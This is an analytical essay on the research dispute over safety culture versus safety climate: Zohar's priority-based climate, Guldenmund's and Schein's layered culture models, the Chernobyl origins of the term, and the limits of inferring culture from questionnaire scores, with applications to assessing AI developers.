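# Safety culture and safety climate: the dispute over the distinction, and what it means for judging AI developers

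## What the two terms mean and what is in dispute

Safety culture and safety climate are terms from the study of accidents in organizations. Both concern how people in a plant, hospital or company think about danger and act on it, as opposed to the equipment and written procedures. Researchers usually measure safety climate by giving staff a questionnaire. Most accounts describe safety culture as deeper and slower to change, and many researchers doubt that a questionnaire can measure it. The term "safety climate" entered safety research mainly through a 1980 study of Israeli industrial companies by the psychologist Dov Zohar, and "safety culture" through the international reports on the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident. Researchers have argued ever since about how the two are related.

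The dispute matters in practice to anyone judging an AI developer (a company that builds frontier AI models). Suppose 82% of a developer's staff say they can raise safety concerns. A journalist or a regulator could conclude that the company has a strong safety culture without noticing that this goes beyond the staff's answers. That conclusion describes something lasting about the whole company and rates it as strong.

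The count supports the claim only if several conditions hold. Staff must have answered honestly and understood "safety concerns" in roughly the same way; one engineer may think of a model that helps people build weapons, another of the wiring in the server room. The figure must hold in the teams that make the dangerous decisions as well as on average. Raising a concern must have some effect. The answers must also reflect something that lasts beyond the month of the survey, and that something must be what the word "culture" refers to. Specialists disagree about what the word refers to.

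### Working definitions

Safety climate can be defined as what members of a group report in common about safety at work, usually in answer to a questionnaire. *Safety Climate in Organizations*, a research review by Griffin and Curcuruto (2016), gives Zohar's definition as the widely used one: "shared perceptions with regard to safety policies, procedures and practices". The review calls one person's view of the workplace psychological climate, and uses safety climate only for views that members of a work group or organization share. By that standard the invented 82% is not yet a finding about climate, because it counts individuals who each spoke for themselves. A real item from a validated Nordic survey of safety climate comes closer: "We who work here can talk freely and openly about safety" (quoted in Gifford and Wietrak, 2022, *Organisational culture and climate*, a review for the British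 professional body for personnel managers).

Safety culture, for working purposes, means the shared, slow-changing beliefs and assumptions that shape how an organization deals with danger. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, a Delft University of Technology doctoral thesis that collects a decade of papers, prefers a broader definition: whatever in an organization's culture affects attitudes and behaviour that raise or lower risk. On that definition every company has a safety culture, including reckless ones. Other authors, including the nuclear advisory group that wrote the Chernobyl reports, use the term as praise for a condition that an organization either reaches or fails to reach. Guldenmund considers the two words a poor match for this reason, since the study of culture ought to be free of value judgements and safety is a value. Edgar Schein, the American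 organizational psychologist whose model much of this field relies on, objects in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (2014) that only groups have cultures, and safety is a goal. At most, the term can loosely describe those of a group's assumptions that bear on safety, and even then executives, engineers and operators in the same company may hold different ones.

Definitions of the two terms vary. Guldenmund looked at sixteen from studies dated 1980 to 1997, nine of climate and seven of culture. Nine of the sixteen mentioned perceptions, six mentioned beliefs and six mentioned attitudes, with some overlap. Five of the six that mentioned attitudes were definitions of culture, although Guldenmund went on to identify attitudes with climate. Beus et al. (2019) still thought it unclear whether different researchers on safety climate were studying the same phenomenon.

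### Scores and constructs

Safety culture and safety climate are both constructs, which are abstract properties that researchers infer from measurements because they cannot observe them directly. Intelligence and personality are familiar examples. Researchers compute a safety climate score from questionnaire answers, and that score can fail to reflect the actual climate accurately.

Guldenmund cites an extreme case from the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, in which people gave opinions of a law that did not exist. Those opinions correlated with their opinions of economic policy, and the only explanation Schuman and Presser could find was general confidence in the government, or the lack of it. So the answers measured something other than opinions of the law. The same could happen at an AI developer, where an employee who admires the company or owns a good deal of its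 stock might tick "agree" to a question about safety out of general goodwill.

More ordinary problems do as much damage. Guldenmund expects that respondents asked to judge a whole organization will probably substitute the part they know. Even a plain word like "management" may mean everyone in the office building to a worker on the shop floor and something much narrower to the people in that building. Aggregation, the step from individual answers to a score for a team or company, can also hide differences between teams. Suppose the invented developer has 1,000 employees, of whom 820 say they can raise concerns and 180 say they cannot. If the 180 are spread evenly, every team looks much like the average. If they all sit in a team of 200 that tests models before release, only 10% of that team feel able to speak up, but the company's figure is still 82%. This difficulty also arises in practice.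 In a study of US Navy crews that Guldenmund describes, Allan Jones and Lawrence James found that they could justifiably combine sailors' answers for divisions such as navigation or radio communication, but not for a whole department or ship.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic treatment of how to connect a score to the construct it is meant to measure. The two can't be compared directly, so the test has to be indirect. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026), a paper on measurement in economics, restates the idea: theory implies what a construct should correlate with, what it should be distinct from and how stable it should be across settings, and a measure that meets more of these expectations becomes more credible, though no single check is decisive. For the question about raising concerns, we would expect the score to rise and fall with the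 concerns that staff actually raise, and to differ from a score for job satisfaction. If it were indistinguishable from job satisfaction, that would be a good reason to stop calling it a measure of safety climate.

AI researchers know this problem from their own benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the same argument to tests of "reasoning" in language models, where people agree on the score but disagree about what ability, if any, it reveals. Researchers should not resolve the disagreement by defining the construct as whatever the test measures. Guldenmund warns that this could happen in safety research, where a questionnaire is built from the themes of earlier questionnaires and "safety climate" could come to mean whatever the questionnaire measures.

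### Schein's three layers

Much of the dispute uses a vocabulary that Schein (2010) set out in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* for organizations of every kind. Schein sorted the contents of a culture into three layers by how visible they are. Artefacts are what an observer can see, hear and record, such as buildings, equipment, procedures, organization charts and behaviour. Espoused values are what members and documents say the organization values. Basic assumptions are convictions that members take so much for granted that they find it inconceivable to act on any other premise, and Schein considered these the essence of the culture. For example, many American companies praise teamwork (an espoused value) yet pay bonuses for individual results (an artefact). When Schein asked groups of employees why, the basic assumption that emerged was that only individuals can really be held accountable.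 This explains both the bonuses and why the talk of teamwork changes so little. An observer would have been misled by the company's statement of values alone, and could only have guessed at the reason for the pay scheme.

### The two positions

Guldenmund places safety climate in the middle layer of this model, because it consists of staff attitudes towards safety, and attitudes belong with espoused values. Basic assumptions lie underneath and explain them. A questionnaire therefore measures something real about a culture, but only its more accessible part, and anyone who wants to understand the answers has to work out the assumptions by other means.

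In Zohar's account, safety always competes with something, such as speed, cost or a delivery date, and employees learn which really comes first by watching what managers reward and punish. Safety climate is their shared perception of that priority, and Zohar treats it as a construct in its own right. The survey items in *Safety Climate* (Zohar, 2018), the slides from a talk for practitioners, therefore describe conduct under pressure, such as a supervisor who "refuses to ignore safety rules when work falls behind schedule". In the slides, Zohar calls culture ambiguous and hard to measure, and advises companies to use climate as a proxy for it and to improve climate instead.

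### Three questions that the dispute runs together

These positions are easier to assess as answers to three different questions than as rival answers to one. Evidence about one question may have no bearing on the others.

One dispute is over **what climate is**. It may consist of attitudes, which evaluate, or perceptions, which describe. "Safety testing here is a waste of time" expresses an attitude. "My manager delays a release when a safety test fails" reports a perception, and somebody who thinks the tests are pointless could still agree with it. Griffin and Curcuruto draw this distinction and complain that many questionnaires mix the two. The line may be less sharp in practice. Guldenmund notes that Benjamin Schneider, an early theorist of organizational climate, drew a similar distinction but admitted that the two are quite hard to separate. Even people who accept Schein's layers disagree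 about where climate belongs. Guldenmund puts it among the espoused values, whereas Schein listed it among the artefacts, as a product of the underlying assumptions. Gifford and Wietrak think that climate does not map neatly onto models of culture.

A separate question is **whether one can infer culture from climate**. Griffin and Curcuruto treat a climate survey as a snapshot of the state of safety at one time, which indicates the underlying culture. Zohar's word "proxy" suggests something similar, so even a researcher who treats climate as a construct of its own may expect it to stand in for culture. Schein was much more doubtful. He thought that surveys claiming to measure culture mostly capture how employees feel about their organization, which is a small part of culture, and he recommended group interviews instead. Schein describes a consultant who asks workers to name an important rule,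 then asks whether it is ever all right to break it, and why. In New York, workers in manholes had not worn their safety glasses on a hot day because the lenses steamed up and they could not see what they were doing. A survey might have recorded that they broke the rule, or that they thought little of it, but missed the reason.

Another of Schein's cases resembles the invented 82% example. An American manager in Asia proposes a plan that a subordinate knows will fail. The subordinate grew up assuming that one never embarrasses a superior, so, according to Schein, objecting does not occur to them. If a survey asked whether staff can raise concerns, such an employee might well sincerely say yes, since no rule forbids it and no one has ever tried. Schein's cases are illustrations from his consulting work, not tests, so they cannot show how often people's answers differ from their assumptions,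 but they do show how this can happen without anyone lying. Labels add to the confusion, because many published studies of "safety culture" use questionnaires that Griffin and Curcuruto would more accurately call measures of climate, and a company that announces the results of a safety culture survey may well have measured its climate.

The last dispute is over **which of the two is more useful for predicting or explaining accidents**. To test prediction, which Cronbach and Meehl distinguished from construct validation, an investigator chooses an outcome, such as injuries, gives the questionnaire, obtains an independent record of the outcome for the same people and computes the correlation. A questionnaire can pass this test while researchers still disagree about what it measures. An account of a company's assumptions may explain an accident afterwards without providing a number for forecasting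 the next one. Guldenmund accepts that basic assumptions have no numerical counterpart, and proposes to test claims about them in the form "if these assumptions hold here, accidents with these causes should follow". Climate could then be used as a performance indicator, alongside audits and accident counts, and culture to explain why accidents happen.

The answers can combine in more ways than the two camps suggest. Someone could agree with Zohar that climate is a perception of priorities and still deny that it reveals anything about deep assumptions. Someone else could agree with Guldenmund that climate is the outer part of culture and find that this outer part predicts injuries well enough for most purposes. Even a strong correlation between climate scores and later injuries would not by itself justify concluding from "82% of staff say they can raise safety concerns" that "this company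 has a strong safety culture", because climate scores can predict injuries even if culture cannot be inferred from them.

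## Two research traditions meet, 1951 to 1999

Psychologists were relating a workplace's climate to its accidents 35 years before "safety culture" became a term. They took the word "climate" from research on leadership. In 1939, Kurt Lewin and colleagues had written of the "social climate" that different leaders created among young campers. Schneider, González-Romá and colleagues, in their research history *Organizational Climate and Culture*, found only one article about climate in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* before 1970: Keenan, Kerr and Sherman's 1951 study of accidents in a car plant.

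Keenan and colleagues correlated ratings of the plant's departments with the frequency and severity of accidents there. By later standards this was barely a study of climate, because supervisors, not workers, supplied the ratings. Each factor was also measured with a single question. In *Organizational Climate and Injury Rate in the Underground Coal Mining Industry*, a paper from the 1970s, Peay and Sanders raise the more damaging objection that the researchers did not allow for differences in how dangerous the departments were. A department that handles molten metal will have more accidents than a parts store, whoever runs it. It may well also be less pleasant to work in, so atmosphere and accidents could correlate even if neither affected the other.

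Kerr nevertheless went on to propose that managers who let workers help set goals earn their trust and loyalty, and that workers with high morale stay alert and have fewer accidents. Peay and Sanders tested this theory in 22 American coal mines, which they visited twice, about seven months apart. At each visit they gave a questionnaire to between 10 and 27 miners and collected the mine's injury figures for the previous three months. If morale prevents injuries, they reasoned, early morale should be more strongly related to later injuries than early injuries are to later morale. They found differences of this kind on nine of 28 scales and concluded that climate and management practices do affect injuries. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they had more scales than mines and accepted differences that would arise by chance up to one time in ten. Each of the nine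 patterns also fitted two opposite explanations, and they chose the one they judged more plausible. But they did collect data at two points in time, which the later founding study of safety climate did not.

The scales used in the mines covered topics ranging from delegation to friendliness, as was typical of climate research then. In 1975 Benjamin Schneider, who much later co-wrote the history of the field, objected that such measures were too broad to predict the narrow outcomes that interested researchers. Schneider argued that a climate is always a climate for something, such as service or safety. A factory can have several climates at once, so that everyone there knows that output matters and that machine guards don't. Schneider and colleagues think this approach produced convincing results. They are partly judging Schneider's own work, but the early evidence included an outside check,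 which found that bank employees' reports about the climate for service in their branches were related to what customers experienced there.

The proposal also mattered for the later dispute about culture. A researcher who studies only the climate for safety doesn't need a theory of the organization's overall character, or to assume that climate is the surface expression of something deeper.

### Does a climate belong to people or to organizations?

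Climate researchers, meanwhile, had a problem they never fully solved, which was that they treated climate as a feature of an organization but measured it by asking individuals. Robert Guion, who in 1973 called organizational climate "one of the fuzziest concepts to come along in some time", asked whether the answers described the organization or the individuals. According to Guldenmund, Guion proposed giving everyone in an organization simple yes-or-no statements about it. If nearly everyone endorses a statement, it probably describes the organization, but if they split, the researcher has mostly learned something about the people.

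A year later Lawrence James and Allan Jones, who also studied the Navy crews, proposed a separate term, "psychological climate", for the individual's view. Most researchers adopted the term, but fewer remembered the accompanying warning that researchers should check perceptions against objective measures before treating them as facts about an organization. Schneider and colleagues quote this warning at length. It was justified because people can agree and still be wrong. For example, a whole night shift may believe that the gas alarm works because it has never gone off.

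In 1985, William Glick described the field as a "conceptual morass". He argued that organizational climate is more than the average of individual perceptions, and that the climates of teams and departments should have their own names. He also expected many individual errors to cancel out when researchers average over a whole organization. *Organizational Climate and Safety* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, dismisses that belief as unfounded. Both views can be right, but about different errors. If one worker is in a bad mood and another in a good one, the average of 20 answers will still be about right. But if all 20 think that the foreman will read their answers, they will all err in the same direction, and averaging won't correct the error.

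Schneider gave more practical advice about how to word questions. Researchers studying individuals can ask about "my supervisor" or "my pay", but those studying an organization should ask about its management and policies. From 1984 researchers also had statistical tests of whether the answers agreed closely enough to justify averaging them.

### Zohar's study of 20 factories

Zohar applied the idea of a specific climate to safety in 1980. The study covered 20 industrial organizations in Israel, from the steel, food, chemical and textile industries. Interviewers gave a 40-item questionnaire to 20 randomly chosen production workers in each organization, for a total of 400 respondents.

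Zohar based his questions on earlier research into how factories with few accidents differed from factories with many. The questions fell into eight groups, or dimensions, within which workers tended to give similar answers. The dimensions were the importance of safety training, management's attitudes to safety, the level of risk, the effect of the required work pace, the status of the safety officer, the status of the safety committee, the effect of safe conduct on promotion, and its effect on social standing. Each gives workers a cue about what careful behaviour is likely to bring them, as when nobody listens to the safety officer or a foreman who takes safety shortcuts is promoted.

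Zohar also had to show that workers in the same factory shared a view of safety. The usual way is to compare how much answers vary within factories with how much they vary between them. If workers differ from their colleagues as much as from workers at other factories, there is no shared climate. Zohar reported that the workers did agree. Glick later estimated the reliability of the factory averages at 0.981 on a scale that ends at 1, so another 20 workers from each factory would have produced nearly the same averages. Individual workers could differ a good deal more than that figure suggests, because averaging the answers of 20 people smooths out their differences.

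To check the climate scores against an outside standard, Zohar asked safety inspectors to rank the factories within each industry by their safety practices and accident-prevention programmes. Zohar then compared the inspectors' rankings with the climate scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the factories and not the size of the gaps between them. Factories with better climates tended to rank higher with the inspectors. But with 20 factories in four industries, each list had only about five, so an inspector who changed their mind about the order of two neighbouring factories could have lowered a perfect correlation to 0.9.

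Workers' views of management's attitudes to safety, and of how relevant safety was to production in general, had the most influence on the level of a factory's safety climate. Zohar already described climate in terms of the "relative importance" that workers believed safe conduct had, which anticipates the later definition of climate in terms of priority. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the practical conclusion was that companies should build safety into the way they control production instead of running it as a separate activity.

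The study could not show that climate was related to accidents, because Zohar compared the scores with inspectors' opinions of practices and programmes, not with injury records. Accidents influenced only the choice of questions, which relied on what other researchers had found in safer factories. Zohar also measured everything only once, so the study could not show whether a good climate leads to good safety programmes or good programmes lead workers to think well of management. Workers and inspectors may also have simply noticed the same visible things, such as a well-staffed safety office. The averages could range from neutral to highly positive, so it is unclear what score a factory would have received if its workers thought management was not serious about safety.

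The first replication did not reproduce the eight dimensions. In 1986 R. L. Brown and H. Holmes gave the 40 questions to 425 workers at ten companies in Wisconsin and Illinois, and found that a model with three dimensions fitted the answers better: how concerned management was about workers' well-being, how actively it responded to that concern, and how physically risky the work was. Five years later Nicole Dedobbeleer and François Béland asked nine questions at nine building sites in Maryland and found two dimensions: management's commitment and the workers' own involvement. Studies of Spanish workers supported the two-dimension model. Differences in statistical method may explain some of the disagreement, and the questions were not all the same. Every study found a dimension concerning management, but the other dimensions seem to depend on who is asked and how.

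Brown and Holmes also found that workers who had had an accident saw the climate differently from workers who had not. But the accidents happened before the survey, and an injury may well lower a worker's opinion of management, so the finding does not establish the missing link between climate and later injuries.

### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The term "safety culture" came from engineers and officials who had to explain the Chernobyl disaster, not from these studies, none of which tried to measure a culture. On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing how long the turbines could keep powering the main pumps after the electricity supply failed. The test required them to switch off some safety systems and run the reactor at unusually low power. When the test went wrong, they lowered all the control rods to shut the reactor down, and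 because the design was unstable, this caused a huge power surge.

An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed the evidence that year. It located the root cause in "the so-called human element" and called for "the creation and maintenance of a 'nuclear safety culture'" to supplement formal procedures. The report hardly defined the phrase, but it referred to violations many times. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2017), in *Safety Culture*, infer from this that the group considered following procedures an important part of safety culture.

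In 1992 the group revised its account of the accident after new information emerged. The chief engineer had approved some of the supposed violations, which were part of the test procedure, and in other cases there had been no procedure to violate. Attention shifted from the operators to the system around them. Designers, operators and regulators had communicated badly, lines of responsibility were unclear, people deferred to authority, and the Soviet industry had not acted on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. Reiman and Rollenhagen think that this made a deficient safety culture look like an even more reasonable explanation. They may be right, but the concept is not very tightly specified if it can fit, without revision, both an account in which operators broke rules and one in which they may not have known they were breaking any.

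The group had already defined safety culture in 1991 as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues at nuclear plants, "as an overriding priority", receive "the attention warranted by their significance". This definition identifies a safety culture by its result, without specifying which characteristics and attitudes produce that result, how they do so, or how an inspector could recognize them before anything goes wrong. To judge whether an issue gets the attention it warrants, someone must already know how significant it is, and the operators' poor understanding of the hazards was part of the problem at Chernobyl.

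The advisory group had to explain one accident and help prevent the next. For that it needed a name for what had been missing and a standard for plants to aim at, but not a theory of how attitudes form or a scale for comparing plants, which is probably why the term arrived without either. It is less clear why the group chose the word "culture". The word was in fashion, since popular management books of the early 1980s had compared companies to tribes, and Schein's book on organizational culture had come out in 1985. Anthropologists and sociologists were studying organizations by spending long periods inside them, but the 1986 report included no comparable study of nuclear plants.

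The idea still spread quickly. Official inquiries into the 1987 fire at King's Cross station in London and the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea treated safety culture as a serious issue. According to Guldenmund, social scientists saw a great opportunity to bring the less tangible side of human behaviour into safety research.

### One questionnaire, two names

By about 1990, the safety profession had a popular term, "safety culture", but no way to measure it, while climate researchers had questionnaires ready to use. New definitions made it easier to apply those questionnaires to safety culture. In 1993, a British advisory committee on nuclear safety defined safety culture as the product of individual and group values, attitudes, perceptions, competencies and patterns of behaviour. Guldenmund considers this the most explicit of the definitions he reviewed. It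 also suited climate researchers, who already collected data on attitudes and perceptions.

Terence Lee used the committee's definition in a 172-question survey with 5,295 respondents at a British nuclear site, and called his subject safety culture. Lee Ostrom and colleagues did the same in an 88-question survey for staff of the US Department of Energy in Idaho and its contractors. Ann Williamson and colleagues, who surveyed 660 Australian workers in 1997, called their subject safety climate but said they aimed to develop an indicator of safety culture. J. J. Berends regarded "culture" as simply the newer word for "climate". All of them gave employees a list of questions and looked for patterns in the answers, so a reader could not tell from the method alone which name a researcher would use.

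Guldenmund found that most of the researchers were pursuing questions that companies or institutions had put to them, and that very few offered any evidence that their questionnaires measured the intended construct or predicted anything. In *Perspectives on safety culture*, Glendon and Stanton explain that managers had come to expect measures of every aspect of performance, so it was hard to resist pressure to quantify culture as well. Yet a 1994 review of 18 questionnaires for organizational culture had found serious flaws in every one. Glendon and Stanton suggest that if researchers use only a scaled questionnaire, they have measured some aspect of climate, whatever they call it.

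Glendon and Stanton also raise a more fundamental objection. They distinguish a functionalist view of culture, in which managers can shape it to serve the company's goals, from an interpretive view, in which all the members create it and no one owns it. A consultant who averages scores across departments in effect takes the functionalist view, by assuming one culture and removing the evidence of several. On this account, managers who then try to steer the culture are likely to fail because they misunderstand what culture is. Sue Cox and Rhona Flin made a similar point about safety in 1998, warning that companies were treating safety culture as a philosopher's stone, the substance that alchemists hoped would turn base metal into gold.

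Researchers responded to the confusion by assigning different methods to climate and culture. In a version circulating by 1999, a questionnaire provides a "snapshot" of climate, whereas measuring culture requires an in-depth investigation of how people in the organization arrive at a shared view. The way managers handle safety links the two, because it expresses the culture and the climate reflects it.

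The snapshot became the standard image of safety climate, particularly after Flin, Kathryn Mearns and colleagues used it in a 2000 review of climate questionnaires. A survey records people's answers at one moment. To establish that it also indicates the underlying culture, researchers would have to study the culture in some other way and compare the results. The image makes this easy to overlook, because calling a survey a snapshot implies that it shows the culture. Flin and colleagues also suggested that a small set of common themes, comparable to the "Big Five" personality traits, might underlie safety climate everywhere. A later study, *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, describes this as somewhat premature because the construct had turned out to be so complicated.

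Glendon and Stanton used the same image more cautiously, writing that a climate survey might provide a snapshot of selected aspects of a culture, but that its findings are hard to interpret in terms of culture without validation. In their own case study, they gave a 58-item questionnaire to staff of one industrial organization in 1994 and 1997, and found significant improvements on seven of the questionnaire's eight factors. Guldenmund cites Belgian research from 1986 in which organizational cultures stayed stable for at least five years. If that is typical, the questionnaire was probably measuring something that changes faster than culture, although this organization may have been unusual or the two groups of respondents may have differed.

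### Denison: one phenomenon, two perspectives

Daniel Denison, an American organizational researcher, had already offered a more radical answer in *What Is the Difference Between Organizational Culture and Organizational Climate?* (1996). The article, which is about organizations in general, starts from the convergence of two fields with different origins. Climate research came from psychologists, who compared many organizations by questionnaire. Culture research came from anthropology and sociology, and its founders held that an outsider has to understand each culture from within, on its own terms. Yet by the early 1990s culture researchers were also using questionnaires and scoring organizations on common dimensions. Denison, who had developed one of these questionnaires himself, thought that this practice contradicted the founding ideas of culture research and looked remarkably like the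 climate research of 20 years before. Schneider and colleagues agree that the new surveys blurred the distinction between culture and climate, especially where they asked about practices and routines.

Denison then compared the definitions, methods and theories in the two literatures. Culture researchers tried to recover the members' own point of view and followed its development over time, while climate researchers applied their own categories and recorded the situation at one moment. But Denison argued that the two groups were offering different interpretations of the same phenomenon, in which people in an organization create a social environment through their dealings with one another and are then influenced by it. Glick had already suggested in 1985 that the differences might prove "more apparent than real".

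This is a persuasive explanation of why the two terms kept being confused. If both groups were describing the same social environment, it is not surprising that a questionnaire could move from one to the other with only a change of title. It also explains why the dispute over averages seemed so urgent to psychologists and so unimportant to anthropologists. Psychologists started from individuals and had to justify every inference from them to the organization, whereas anthropologists treated the organization as something like a tribe and saw no need for such a justification.

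Denison compared what researchers had written, but did not test whether a survey and an ethnographic study of the same companies would produce the same account. The article therefore does not show that one kind of evidence can replace the other, even if both describe the same organization. It also leaves open how much of an organization's assumptions a questionnaire can detect, and which method would give earlier warning of an accident.

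## Zohar: climate as shared perceptions of priority, 2000 to 2017

Guldenmund treats climate as the more accessible part of a culture, while Zohar was more interested in what employees learn from watching their managers. From 2000 onward, Zohar narrowed the concept to a group's shared perception of which takes priority when safety conflicts with the company's other goals.

### What staff watch for

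Companies ask their workers to be careful, work quickly and keep costs down. When workers can do all three, nobody learns much about the company's real priorities. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, accept that safety may well increase output in the long run. In the short run, though, the goals usually conflict, and workers see how managers rank them. The priority managers give safety in these conflicts is its enacted priority, which can differ a good deal from the priority in the company's policy documents.

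Workers learn little from a single event. A foreman who once lets a crew work without harnesses may have had a good reason. But if he does it every time the job falls behind schedule, the crew will conclude that speed comes first, even if the posters on the wall say safety does. They will also expect praise and better shifts for working fast, and most will work accordingly. In Zohar's slides for practitioners, the typical clue is whether a colleague, Joe, was rewarded for meeting a deadline even though he broke some safety rules to do it.

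Zohar and Luria had some direct evidence for this account from their 2004 study of army field units, which looked at how leaders resolved conflicts between safety and the mission. The more often a leader decided in favour of safety, the higher the unit's climate score. The more consistently a leader decided across different situations, the more closely the soldiers agreed with one another. Agreement is therefore separate from the climate's level, and Zohar and Luria call it climate strength. A leader who always puts the mission first should produce a low but strong climate, because every soldier knows that safety comes second.

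The narrower definition also addressed the lack of agreement about which dimensions make up safety climate. Other researchers had failed to reproduce the eight dimensions of Zohar's 1980 questionnaire, and Griffin and Curcuruto noted in their review that measures of safety climate had by then included more than fifty variables. Zohar and Luria noticed that studies disagreed about most of the dimensions but repeatedly found one for management's commitment to safety, so they treated it as the core of the concept and dropped the rest. In 2000, Griffin, Andrew Neal and Peter Hart had also used a short list, but with four dimensions: management values, communication, training and safety systems.

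### Four statements that sound alike

Suppose a haulage company asks its drivers whether they agree with four statements. The first three are made up, and the last comes from a questionnaire for long-haul drivers in Zohar's slides.

- An attitude: "Rest breaks waste good driving time."
- Job satisfaction: "All in all, I am happy working here."
- Official policy: "The company has a written limit on driving hours."
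- Enacted priority: "My dispatcher overlooks log discrepancies if I deliver on time." (The log is the driver's record of hours.)

A driver's opinion of rest breaks doesn't show whether the dispatcher insists on them. A driver may love the job because the pay is by the mile and the dispatcher never looks at the log, in which case satisfaction is high but the climate is poor. Drivers at a company that ignores its written limit can still truthfully confirm that the limit exists. Only the statement about the dispatcher bears on what a driver who is running three hours late can expect to happen next, and in Zohar's theory that expectation guides behaviour. The distinction also seems to have some practical value, since Griffin and Curcuruto cite a 2006 meta-analysis in which questionnaires that focused clearly on perceptions tended to predict accidents better.

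Zohar and Luria also distinguish climate from good leadership. Staff may find a supervisor open and fair and still learn from that supervisor that deadlines come first. In a 2002 study by Zohar, groups whose leaders had the same style had very different climates, depending on how much the leaders' superiors cared about safety. The exception was a strongly "transformational" style, one that inspires staff, which was associated with a good climate regardless of the superiors' priorities.

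Zohar and Luria's questionnaire only partly follows the theory. Only three of its 16 statements about top management plainly set safety against schedules, speed or cost, such as the one about correcting hazards quickly "even if it's costly". Five of the 16 statements about the direct supervisor mention pressure, lateness, fatigue or discomfort. Other statements are about whether managers hold safety-awareness events or hand out a lot of information, which a company could do regularly while its supervisors ignored the rules.

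Zohar and Luria deliberately asked workers about what managers declare as well as what they do. But the workers' answers about declarations correlated so strongly with their answers about enforcement and training (above 0.80) that Zohar and Luria combined everything into a single score. Managers who talk about safety may also tend to enforce it, or workers may answer every question from a general opinion of their boss. The theory requires workers to distinguish what managers say from what they do, and these answers do not show that the workers did so.

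A smaller problem is that Zohar and Luria left negatively worded statements out of the supervisor's scale because workers were reluctant to answer them, so it has nothing like the statement about the dispatcher. Another is that workers can only report on conflicts they have seen. Workers in a new team that has never been late would have to guess how to answer a statement about what the supervisor does when work falls behind schedule. Beus et al. make the broader complaint that many climate scales leave out part of the concept and include material that doesn't belong to it.

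### The "logical error"

In a chapter for Schneider and Barbera's *Oxford handbook of organizational climate and culture* (2014), Zohar argued that researchers cannot work back from climate, as a perception of priorities, to the underlying culture. The argument starts from a layered view of culture, in which a few deep beliefs can produce many surface features that employees perceive. A researcher who has only the employees' perceptions cannot tell which beliefs lie behind them. Zohar therefore considered it a "logical error" to build a scale from such perceptions and call it a measure of culture.

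Zohar's argument needs a further premise, which is that different causes can produce the same effect. This is what makes a cause hard to identify, as when a fever fits measles and many other illnesses. Having many effects doesn't make a cause harder to find, since a doctor who sees a fever, a cough and a rash can diagnose measles more easily than one who sees only the fever. The premise is easy to grant. If workers report that managers at their plant are strict about safety goggles, the managers may believe that an eye is worth more than an hour's output, or they may believe that an inspector could walk in at any moment.

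Some invented numbers show how much further observations can help. Suppose strictness about goggles is 90% likely if managers care about injuries and 80% likely if they only fear inspectors. If both motives seemed equally likely at the start, the report about goggles raises the probability that managers care to just 53%. Suppose they are also equally strict on the night shift, when inspectors never come (80% likely if they care, 20% if they only fear inspectors), and they paid for a machine guard that inspections don't cover (70% against 10%). Multiplying the three ratios, 1.125 × 4 × 7, gives odds of 31.5 to 1 that managers care, or about 97%.

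This calculation assumes that the observations are independent of one another once the belief is known, and that only two beliefs are possible. It would no longer hold if the managers might have a third belief, such as that their insurer will drop them after one more claim, because they would then do all of these things without caring much about people's eyes. Nobody has measured such probabilities for real companies. Still, the example shows how someone can infer beliefs from what they observe, by listing the candidate beliefs and looking for situations in which they would lead to different conduct. Schein's consultant does much the same by asking workers when it is all right to break a rule.

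An average score is poorly suited to this purpose because it hides the differences that would reveal what the managers believe. A plant that rates 5 when inspectors might come and 1 at night has the same average as a plant that rates 3 around the clock. Zohar's objection therefore applies to anyone who infers a belief from one feature, or from a total that mixes many features together, but not to someone who looks at the pattern across features.

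### From patterns to enacted values

Zohar and David Hofmann had already published a model in 2012 that joins the two concepts by inferring the deeper layers of culture from patterns in climate. Employees see how safety ranks against other goals in many situations and over a long time, and the pattern reveals the values managers act on, as opposed to those they announce. Hofmann, Burke and Zohar restated the model in *100 Years of Occupational Safety Research*, a 2017 review of the field.

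At an imaginary refinery, managers say that safety always comes first. Operators see them shut the plant for a leaking pipe in January, when demand is low, and again for half a day in March. In July, when a shutdown would cost a week of peak sales, the managers keep the plant running with a similar leak. After a few more such episodes, the operators could work out that the enacted value is to put safety first as long as it costs no more than about a day's output. They could not have learned this from any single episode or from the official statement.

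The managers may act this way because they think that small leaks never kill anyone, that head office would replace them after one bad quarter, or that accidents are the operators' own fault. Any of these beliefs could be a basic assumption in Schein's sense, and the managers' behavior fits all of them. Knowing the enacted values therefore tells an observer more than the espoused values do, but not which basic assumptions lie behind them.

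Zohar's 2014 objection is probably compatible with the model. He was probably objecting to a short cut, in which a researcher gives the questionnaire once, adds up the answers and calls the total culture. If he meant instead that perceptions of the surface can never reveal anything deeper, the model does withdraw part of the objection, and he contradicted both what he wrote in 2012 and what he put his name to in 2017. Those dates make a change of mind unlikely. Still, his wording in 2014 is stronger than it needs to be.

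Zohar's own theory raises a remaining difficulty, because he holds that workers have already found the pattern before they see a questionnaire. A worker who agrees that the supervisor enforces the rules even when work is late is summing up months of observation. If so, a well-made climate questionnaire already contains evidence about enacted values, and the only mistakes are to average that evidence carelessly or to claim that it reveals basic assumptions. In the 2018 slides, Zohar similarly described the shared assessments as "indicative of underlying values", and he was content for companies to use climate as a proxy for culture.

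The slides also give a reason to doubt that climate scores measure basic assumptions. *Zohar Dov*, a memorial page from his university, Technion, records that Zohar (1945–2023) was known for interventions in factories, and the slides describe several of them. One aimed to raise subcontractors' climate scores by 10% every quarter, with an annual bonus of 10%. A subcontractor that started at 3.0 on the five-point scale and met every target would reach about 4.4 within a year. Managers can change what they do in that time, but basic assumptions are supposed to change much more slowly, so a score that can rise this fast probably reflects conduct. With a bonus attached, it may also reflect people's willingness to give higher ratings.

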